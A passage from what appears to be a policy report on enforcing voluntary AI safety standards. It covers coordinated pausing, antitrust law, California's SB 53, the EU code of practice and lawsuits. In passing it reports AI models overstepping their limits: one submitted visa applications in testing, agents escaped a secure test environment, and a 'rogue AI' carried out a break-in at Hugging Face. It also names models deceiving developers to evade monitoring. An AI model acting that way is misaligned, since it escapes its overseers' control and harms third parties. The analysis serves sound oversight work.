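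This arrangement is poorly suited to catching cheats. Members may use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards and evaluations, and disciplining another member is not one of them. This restriction makes sense because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, companies will share less if they fear penalties or a competitive disadvantage. A developer that finds a way around its own filter should warn the others at once, but it won't if they might use the warning against it. For the same reason, many airlines promise not to punish pilots for honestly reporting mistakes.

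The Forum therefore separates sharing among peers from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a public authority. The American government began to demand such reports in October 2026. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (cited in Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The administration's AI task force responded by telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A reporting rule helps most with accidents, because a company that has deliberately hidden a failed test is unlikely to report itself.

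### Deciding whether it was a breach

When breaches are rare, most accusations of a breach may be false. If five of 100 launches break the rule, monitors might catch four of them but also wrongly suspect 10 per cent of the 95 that comply. They would then make about 14 accusations, of which only four would be true. Punishing companies on that evidence alone would soon drive honest ones out of the agreement.

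Rivals are poor judges because they gain customers if the accused company is found guilty. They may also be lenient if they expect to be accused next. The accused company will say that the reviewers misread two of the plans, as in the earlier example of the faulty textbook, and sometimes it will be right. A small panel without financial ties to any developer could repeat the disputed test within a few weeks. The company would have to agree in advance to hand over the model and the records, because a company that expects to lose will not volunteer them afterwards.

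### Making it expensive

Publicizing a breach costs rivals almost nothing. But when a company accuses a competitor of recklessness, people may take it for marketing, so an evaluator's statement carries more weight. Bad publicity works best on companies that sell to nervous customers or want to raise money from the public. It also has a drawback in this case, because a terrorist who hears that a model produced nine workable pathogen plans learns which model to use.

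How much expulsion hurts a developer depends on what membership provides. A company expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would stop receiving warnings about attacks, which would make its models easier to abuse. The other members would do better to keep sending the warnings and take away a certificate that customers value.

Business customers could do much more damage by writing the shared standard into their contracts. The developer in an earlier example would gain $4 billion by launching six months early. Suppose its revenue is $20 billion a year, 30 per cent of it from customers who would leave over a breach. Losing them for one year would cost it $6 billion in revenue. If the chance of detection were 50 per cent, the expected loss would be $3 billion, less than the gain from launching early. If the customers stayed away for two years, the expected loss would rise to $6 billion and exceed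 the gain. However, many customers would find it expensive to change supplier, and they might prefer the more capable model.

Insurers could charge a careless developer more. But the premium would reflect only the claims an insurer might have to pay, which are capped by the policy's limit. If a breach raises the yearly chance of a claim on a $1 billion policy from 1 to 3 per cent, the fair premium rises by $20 million, which is trivial beside a $4 billion gain. Insurers may also prefer not to cover AI. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. A refusal to insure might worry a developer's business customers more than a higher premium would worry the developer.

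Skilled staff are harder to replace than customers or insurance. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. This showed how much power the employees had, but they used it to overturn a decision by the board that was supposed to restrain the company. Researchers who leave over safety have so far left one at a time. The Straits Times reported that, two days after Amodei's essay, former Google DeepMind researcher Bilal Chughtai backed Jacob Coxon's warnings. A few resignations may embarrass a developer, but they also remove the people most likely to object to its next breach.

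### Coordinated pausing

Developers could also agree in advance on how they will all respond to a failed test, as Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. The developers then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only when the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

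The shared pause makes it easier for a company to report its results honestly. A company that reports a score of nine and stops alone lets its rivals get ahead, so it is tempted to hide the result. If its rivals stop too, it keeps its position. The rivals also have their own reason to stop, because one using similar methods may be a few weeks away from the same capability.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. The developer announces its failed test, and journalists, staff and politicians ask the others why they are carrying on. This version needs no contract or new institution. But if a rival carries on, the only penalty is some bad publicity, and the public may not know enough to judge which research counts as related.

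In the second version, the developers agree on the conditions for a pause. They could specify the test, the limit of four plans, and the work that has to stop, which leaves much less to argue about when a pause might be due. Each developer still has to trust the others to run the test honestly. Competition law is also a serious problem, since rivals would be promising each other to stop work.

In the third version, a single auditor tests every developer's models, and the developers agree to pause if any model fails. This solves much of the problem of trust, because the auditor can apply one method throughout and tell the other developers to pause without revealing whose model failed or how advanced it is. Revealing those details could make the race worse. But an error by the auditor affects every developer, and developers who dislike its findings can refuse to renew their contracts. Separate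 contracts with the auditor may not remove the legal risk either, because American courts have sometimes treated parallel contracts with one central company as an agreement among the other companies.

The fourth version replaces the agreement with law. Developers must run the tests and pause if they find dangerous capabilities. A regulator can fine a company that refuses, and the company cannot opt out. Within the country that passes the law, this version does the most to stop a developer determined to cheat, but other developers no longer enforce the rules.

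Any of the four could stop the industry too often. If five developers each test four models a year, and the test wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe models, the chance of at least one needless pause each year is 64 per cent. Developers would soon ignore failed tests. Requiring a model to fail a second, independent test before anyone else pauses would cut that chance to about 5 per cent, but it would delay the pause by a few weeks when the danger is real.

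OpenAI acted alone when it paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training again after its agents escaped a secure test environment. No agreement required its rivals to join either pause. A scheme limited to releases would not have covered either one, because both were pauses in training.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

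The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, could eventually take on parts of all three tasks. The companies had not announced a launch by early December 2026. The most detailed public account is still the September report by The Information, which 李 summarises.

According to that account, the authority would support outside testing before deployment and write rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also spell out how companies should carry out promises they have already made, and accredit independent auditors. These last two jobs could be very useful. A standard definition of "remediated", for instance, would make the White House accord much harder to evade. The planners have not settled the authority's membership, whether it would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the government's centre.

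The planners have discussed possible leaders, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes. The planners had not yet contacted some of the people on the list. Barnes would bring expertise, but METR already works inside two of the three founding companies, and the authority would be accrediting auditors like METR. The authority would need firm conflict-of-interest rules from the beginning.

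The companies based the plan on FINRA, but Stan notes that reports do not describe any enforcement powers. FINRA's powers come largely from features that the authority lacks.

| | FINRA | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A federal statute on securities associations | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Undecided |
| Inspection | Can demand records and testimony from members | Undecided |
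| Penalties | Fines, suspension and exclusion from the business | Not set out |
| Approval of rules | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of them | No government oversight planned |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | Not set out |

In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let brokers form associations under the SEC's supervision. Membership of FINRA's predecessor was voluntary at first, but the act allowed members to deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave each other, so a broker who stayed out could lose a good deal of business. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers.

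The early history is somewhat encouraging for the AI companies, because a voluntary body did attract and discipline members. It could do so because membership was worth money and a statute let members treat outsiders worse. No such statute would protect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic if they jointly refused to deal with a developer outside their authority.

The SEC's supervision also protects the firms that FINRA judges. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. An expelled broker can go out of business within weeks, so a later appeal is of little use. An AI authority whose certificate became essential for selling models would need a similar safeguard, and a founder such as Google should not decide a case against Meta.

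李 reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the result, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution. The authority could begin to answer that criticism by publishing what it will do when one of its founders breaks a rule.

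### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and the engineers could not substitute their own judgment.

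AI developers could face the same difficulty. They would want a limit on pathogen plans mainly to protect people other than their customers, and a judge who follows the engineers' case may refuse to weigh those people's lives against a loss of competition. A developer would do better to argue that customers cannot judge a model's safety and that a common standard helps them compare products. American courts will readily consider that argument, though it is a much less important reason for the limit.

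A fair procedure also matters. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states and cities adopt as law, was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 to 390. A plastic-pipe company sued the largest steel-pipe maker and won $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). It accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they are based on objective expert judgment and the process keeps interested companies from biasing the result. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled a standards authority and it set a limit that Meta's models failed, they would risk a similar lawsuit.

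The Court also said in that case that a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". There is therefore no sharp line between a safety standard and an agreement to withhold products. The table gives rough predictions for five agreements that AI developers might make.

| Agreement | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
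| Everyone runs the same biological test | Usually lawful |
| An independent body certifies models that pass, and companies remain free to release others | Usually lawful if the process is fair |
| Nobody releases a model that scores above four | Open to challenge, but defensible if good evidence supports the limit |
| Nobody releases a new model before March | Very risky, because it limits output however safe a model is |
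| Everyone refuses to deal with customers of a developer that broke the rules | Very risky, because it is a boycott |

There is good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree on release dates. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on exhaust pollution to delay the devices that would reduce it. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge.

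The law on boycotts limits what developers may jointly do to a rival that breaks a shared standard. In the 1930s, a guild of American dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs, and ran its own tribunals to enforce the rule. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was wrong. An AI developer can refuse on its own to work with a reckless rival, but developers take a serious legal risk if they agree to refuse together.

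Expulsion from a voluntary body is legally safer. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that expulsion is not automatically illegal unless the body has market power or controls something companies need to compete. The legal risk is therefore highest for the bodies whose expulsions are most likely to work.

European law gives developers more room to defend an agreement on safety grounds. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. But its third paragraph exempts an agreement that brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

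In 2000 the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing or importing their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. AI developers could try a similar calculation to justify withholding models above a danger limit, though the benefit of preventing a pandemic is much harder to estimate than a saving in electricity.

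In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. An agreement among AI developers not to test for more than two weeks would face the same objection, so developers have a legal reason as well as a moral one to leave each other free to be stricter.

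### Does the industry need an exemption?

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 led to a lawsuit within a week. Four paying users of AI services filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this made the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's remarks about an exemption.

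The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and several executives publicly praising the same idea may not amount to one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the plaintiffs sued, but its own test results are enough to explain that decision. The potential damages could still deter cooperation. If a court found that 20 million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for six months, the damages would be $240 million, which the Sherman Act would triple to $720 million.

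Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American law generally protects competitors who lobby together for a rule, even one that would benefit them, but not if they put the rule into effect among themselves before the government adopts it. Informal encouragement from the White House does not give them immunity either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies that said federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices.

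AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360. Their best argument is that nobody can plan a joint pause under the threat of triple damages. Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair, questioned the companies' sincerity but was giving only his personal opinion, Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the AI task force that agreed the December audit deadlines with the companies, Stan notes. The head of one of the country's two main competition enforcers is therefore already helping to supervise the companies' cooperation on audits.

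Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One notes that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thinks the engineers' case may prevent agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for safety, and prefers guidance because officials can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. A third thinks any explicit coordination needs an exemption or guidance, to avoid a "slippery slope". The Chamber is a business lobby that chose its own contributors, so their answers show a range of informed opinion but are not a survey of the profession.

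Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that developers already have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. A favourable letter would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing. A 2004 law limits private claims against some standards organisations to actual damages, but it does not cover the companies that take part in them.

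The Defense Production Act of 1950 may let developers legally coordinate a real slowdown. It allows companies to make voluntary agreements that the government considers necessary for national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims if they follow the approved plan. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the attorney general and the FTC monitor the effects on competition. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act to let competing companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment.

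Most of what developers must do to catch a peer breaking the standards, such as running the same tests, admitting evaluators and publishing the results, probably needs no exemption. Guidance would be enough to reassure worried lawyers. The companies need special permission mainly for joint pauses and joint punishment, which are also the powers they could most easily abuse. If Congress or the President grants it, the permission should cover only pauses that follow a failed safety test, expire after a fixed time, and are agreed with a public official present.

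## When does the law give force to a voluntary standard?

Contract law seldom lets the public enforce a developer's voluntary safety promise, because the company made it to the world at large and got nothing in return. But three American states have now passed laws about frontier developers' safety policies, and under California's, a company that breaks its own policy also breaks the law. A developer that publishes a limit of four workable pathogen plans in testing, then releases a model that produced nine, may therefore have more to fear from a state attorney general than from its rivals.

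### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company must publish a short report with each new model but does not need a safety framework, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

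A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, such as danger thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from models it uses internally. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help in making a biological weapon.

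One of the ten subjects is how the company reviews its test results and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. The law does not specify which results are too dangerous. If the framework requires only that executives consider the results, they can consider the nine plans, launch on Monday and comply. If it bars the company from releasing a model that scores above four, the same launch is illegal. The law therefore makes binding whatever duty the framework sets, whether to follow a process or to achieve an outcome.

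This could matter for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Another of the ten subjects is how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If the authority adopted the limit of four, a large developer would have to describe its approach to such practices but could decline to adopt the limit. If the developer copied the limit into its framework, California could punish it for exceeding the limit, even though the authority has no legal power.

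By the time it launches a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them. It can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must explain why. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The developer in the example could therefore keep the nine plans secret but could not claim to have passed the test.

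SB 53 is stricter about marginal risk than some of the companies. A developer can disregard information that people can already find in similar form, but only if they can find it somewhere other than an AI model. It can therefore ignore a recipe in a public library, but not one available only from a rival's chatbot.

### Breaking a framework or rewriting it

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, which is at most $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The developer in the earlier example stood to gain $4 billion by launching six months early, so it would take 4,000 violations at the maximum penalty to cancel the gain. An official finding that the developer had broken its own safety policy might hurt it more, because customers and injured people could use the finding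 against it. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so a developer that complies with it can still be liable under other laws.

A company can also avoid a violation by changing its framework. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval or have to give advance notice. It could raise its limit from four to ten on Sunday, launch on Monday and explain the change a few weeks later. The risk summary would be due at launch, so people might notice the change then.

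A waiting period would discourage this. If a weaker framework had to wait 30 days after publication to take effect, the developer in the example could launch sooner by building its filter, which takes two weeks. The rule would need an exception for honest corrections, such as the test with the faulty textbook, and an outside reviewer could approve those faster.

The attorney general also has to find out about a violation. SB 53 protects employees who report one, but only those whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility, and according to the legislature's analysis, contractors lost their protection. An engineer outside the safety team who learned of a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower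 law.

### The first year in California

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a team led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviews SB 53 a year after it passed. During that year, several previously hypothetical risks were documented. The report describes the law as a way of gathering evidence, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasons for them, and public bodies check what the companies say. It concludes that California still needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

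The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the second problem. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. The analysis for the California Legislature shows that legislators deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

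Reporting loses much of its value if the definition excludes near misses, because a break-in that hurts nobody can reveal the same fault as one that hurts someone. Airlines report near misses for this reason.

The public has little official information about how well the law is working. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first annual summary of them is not due until 2027. Impartial experts are also scarce. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

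California has passed two further laws on audits. SB 813, which covers private certification, passed without the broad defence in its early version. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, which is roughly how courts already treat industry custom. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited, and Moses finds no California law that sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release.

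### The European code of practice

In Europe the legal duty came before the voluntary standard. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure their models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they are meeting these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

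A developer that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. A developer that does not sign has the same duties and must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it meets them. The Commission has said it may ask non-signatories for more information. It also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

The code's safety and security chapter makes release depend on the outcome of a risk assessment. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, test the model against them and leave a safety margin. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment,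 or restrict or withhold the model.

The company still chooses its own tiers, as under the Seoul commitments, but it has to justify them to the Commission's AI Office. It does not need permission to launch, but it sends the Office a report on the model by the time of launch, or shortly afterwards if the Office allows a delay. In the failed-test example, a signatory that had set its limit at four could not launch without the filter, while one with a limit of ten could launch, though officials could question why it considered nine workable plans acceptable.

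The code makes two allowances for models comparable to ones already on the market. A signatory can do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code appeared. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests and raise no materially different risks. The signatory also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so in practice it will usually have to use one of its own. The second allowance exempts a model from the code's security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. Neither allowance lets a company drop its safeguards against misuse because a rival has been careless.

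Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, although models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Officials can now demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. They can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. That is 600 times California's penalty for one violation, but well below the $4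 billion gain from an early launch. The power to close the European market to a model may therefore deter developers more than the fine does.

The Act also lets the Commission make a developer's promise binding. If officials suspect a serious risk, they can begin a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to take particular safety measures, the Commission can accept the offer and turn it into a legal obligation. A developer could therefore be required to build a particular filter that it previously had no duty to build.

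A company can avoid these powers by keeping a model out of Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which GovAI published in June 2026, describes how frontier companies sometimes released models there late or not at all. Staying away protects the company from European penalties, but Europeans could still catch a disease that someone created with the model elsewhere.

### New York's RAISE Act

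Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version drops the legislature's ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

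| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Must a developer withhold a dangerous model? | If its own framework says so | If its own framework says so | Yes, under the code, if it judges the risk unacceptable |
| Explicit power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |
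| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

California Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incidents. Congress could still override all three laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that displaces it.

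### When a safety promise is a false statement

Older laws against deception can also apply to a voluntary promise, including one by a company too small for SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. A company deceives its customers if it tells them something false that is likely to affect their decisions. If the developer's website said it never released a model scoring above four while it was selling one that scored nine, a business customer who cared about safety could reasonably feel misled.

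Privacy policies became enforceable in this way. No general federal law required American websites to have one, but the FTC began to act against companies that broke theirs. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company accepted an order without paying a fine. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. By then the FTC could enforce the order and no longer had to rely on Facebook's original promises.

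State penalties can be larger than SB 53's because a court may count many violations. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its deceptive practices law and other doctrines, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. If a court counted 500,000 misled customers as separate violations in such a case, the maximum penalty would be $5 billion, more than the gain from the early launch. But judges rarely impose anything near the maximum, and a state must first prove that the statements were deceptive.

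A cautious lawyer can prevent much of this liability by replacing "We will not release a model above this limit" with a statement that is nearly impossible to disprove, such as "we take biological risk seriously." Deception law also requires honesty about a release more than restraint, so a developer that announced its score of nine and its decision to launch anyway would not have deceived anyone.

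### Statements to investors

American securities law forbids a company to mislead investors about facts that matter to them. A false claim about safety can violate this law, since investors care about lawsuits and delayed launches. When a company first offers shares to the public, buyers can sue over a material misstatement in its registration statement without proving that the company intended to deceive them.

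The case of the Brazilian mining company Vale shows the uses and limits of this law for safety. One of Vale's dams collapsed in January 2019, killing 270 people. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued in 2022, alleging that Vale had obtained false certificates of the dam's stability and assured investors that its dams met strict standards. Vale settled in 2023 for about $56 million. The suit concerned investors' losses from trusting Vale's assurances, and the families downstream had to seek compensation elsewhere.

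An AI developer could likewise face a claim if it told investors that it never releases a model without independent testing when it had already done so. Courts are less receptive to complaints about general ideals. Hewlett-Packard investors claimed that the company's code of ethics had misled them, because its chief executive had broken it. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because it considered such a code aspirational. Companies also have some protection for predictions that come with clear warnings, though not in an initial public offering. These rules make it safer for a company to tell investors that it hopes to follow a standard than to say that it does.

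Shareholders may also prefer the early launch. If a company tells them that it has abandoned its limit of four and expects to earn $4 billion as a result, they have no reason to sue for deception, and some will buy more shares.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in that SB 53's reporting rule had missed. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit alleges OpenAI deceived the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards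 it had produced since. The case is at an early stage.

Besides deception, the suit alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's safety or other common rights. This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI promised, so a developer that had never published a framework could also face it. A court order could affect future models more than a fine would. If a judge ordered OpenAI to adopt certain safeguards before running or releasing a dangerous model, ignoring the order would be contempt of court.

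Nuisance claims against manufacturers have a mixed record. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew its dangers, and they settled for $305 million two years later. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the doctrine to an opioid maker. Bonta has to persuade a court that OpenAI's methods threaten the general public, although the July break-in harmed one company and OpenAI has since changed its safeguards. The deception claim may be easier to prove, because the judge can compare what OpenAI told people with what its staff knew.

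### A power to stop a release

On 18 November a committee of Britain's House of Commons argued that no one in the country could reliably stop a dangerous launch. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute tests models with developers' cooperation, but it is not a regulator, and the committee points out that cooperation does not guarantee any action "when public and company safety assessments differ". If the institute repeated the pathogen trial and counted nine plans where the developer had counted three, the developer could still launch.

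The committee argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. It wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which would require legislation, and stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as published weights. The committee acknowledges that most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British order could keep a model out of British hospitals but could not recall weights that a foreign company had put online.

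California published similar recommendations the same day. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing and have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also proposes limits on AI that designs its own successors. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature would have to turn most of this into law.

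Opponents of detailed legislation fear that it would preserve today's mistakes. AEI favours starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can be updated. SB 53's own computing threshold could become outdated in this way. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2027 and fall outside the law, although it would be just as dangerous. State officials must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. A law that specified the forty-volunteer trial would also become outdated once researchers found a better test.

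This is a good argument against writing test procedures into a statute, but a weaker one against a power to stop releases. New York's original ban on "unreasonable" risk specified no test, and courts have applied standards of reasonableness to new machines for well over a century. However, officials may misuse a general power, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon gives developers good reason to worry about that. The law could reduce the danger by requiring the government to publish its reasons for stopping a release, ending the order after perhaps 60 days unless a court extended it, and allowing a quick appeal. Sixty days would have been ample time to build the filter in the example.

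### Would developers promise less?

If the law punishes only broken promises, a company can protect itself by making fewer of them. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it promises not to release a model with a risk score above four and then releases one that scores five. A rival that set its limit at fifty can release a model that scores nine without violating SB 53. Because the more careful company is the one fined, other developers may make their promises vaguer.

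SB 53's own penalties are probably too small to make companies write less precise promises. A company that made twenty precise promises, each with a 5 per cent chance of an accidental breach in a given year, would average one breach a year, with expected penalties of at most $1 million. That is trivial for a company with revenue of $20 billion. But if the same promises also created a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing a $5 billion deception case, the expected cost of that risk would be $50 million a year, and the company's lawyers would start making the promises less precise.

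Some evidence fits this prediction. Anthropic loosened its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but its stated worry about rivals is enough to explain the change. Stronger evidence is that Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. This lets a company put its ambitious promises in one document and the promises it expects a state to enforce in another.

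However, both companies made new promises later that year, such as wider access for outside evaluators. Customers, staff and politicians were demanding assurances, and the companies gave them despite the fear of a lawsuit. SB 53 also requires large developers to address all ten subjects, so they cannot stay completely silent. The law is therefore more likely to make promises vaguer than to eliminate them.

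Europe's approach reduces the incentive to promise less, because the AI Act still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the code. California could get closer to this by setting a minimum that every large developer must meet, as Newsom's advisers recommend. Even a developer that promised only the minimum would then have to keep its model below the state's limit. If a developer promised more and broke the extra promise in good faith, it could face a smaller penalty, provided it reported the breach itself and the model stayed within the limit.

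## How well have voluntary standards worked?

The record so far suggests that companies readily keep safety promises that require little of them or bring good publicity, and often neglect the rest. Researchers have checked several sets of promises companies have made about AI since 2023, and have studied chemical makers and nuclear power stations for much longer. Most of this evidence is about whether companies kept their promises, and it is much harder to show that keeping them made anyone safer.

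### The 2023 White House commitments

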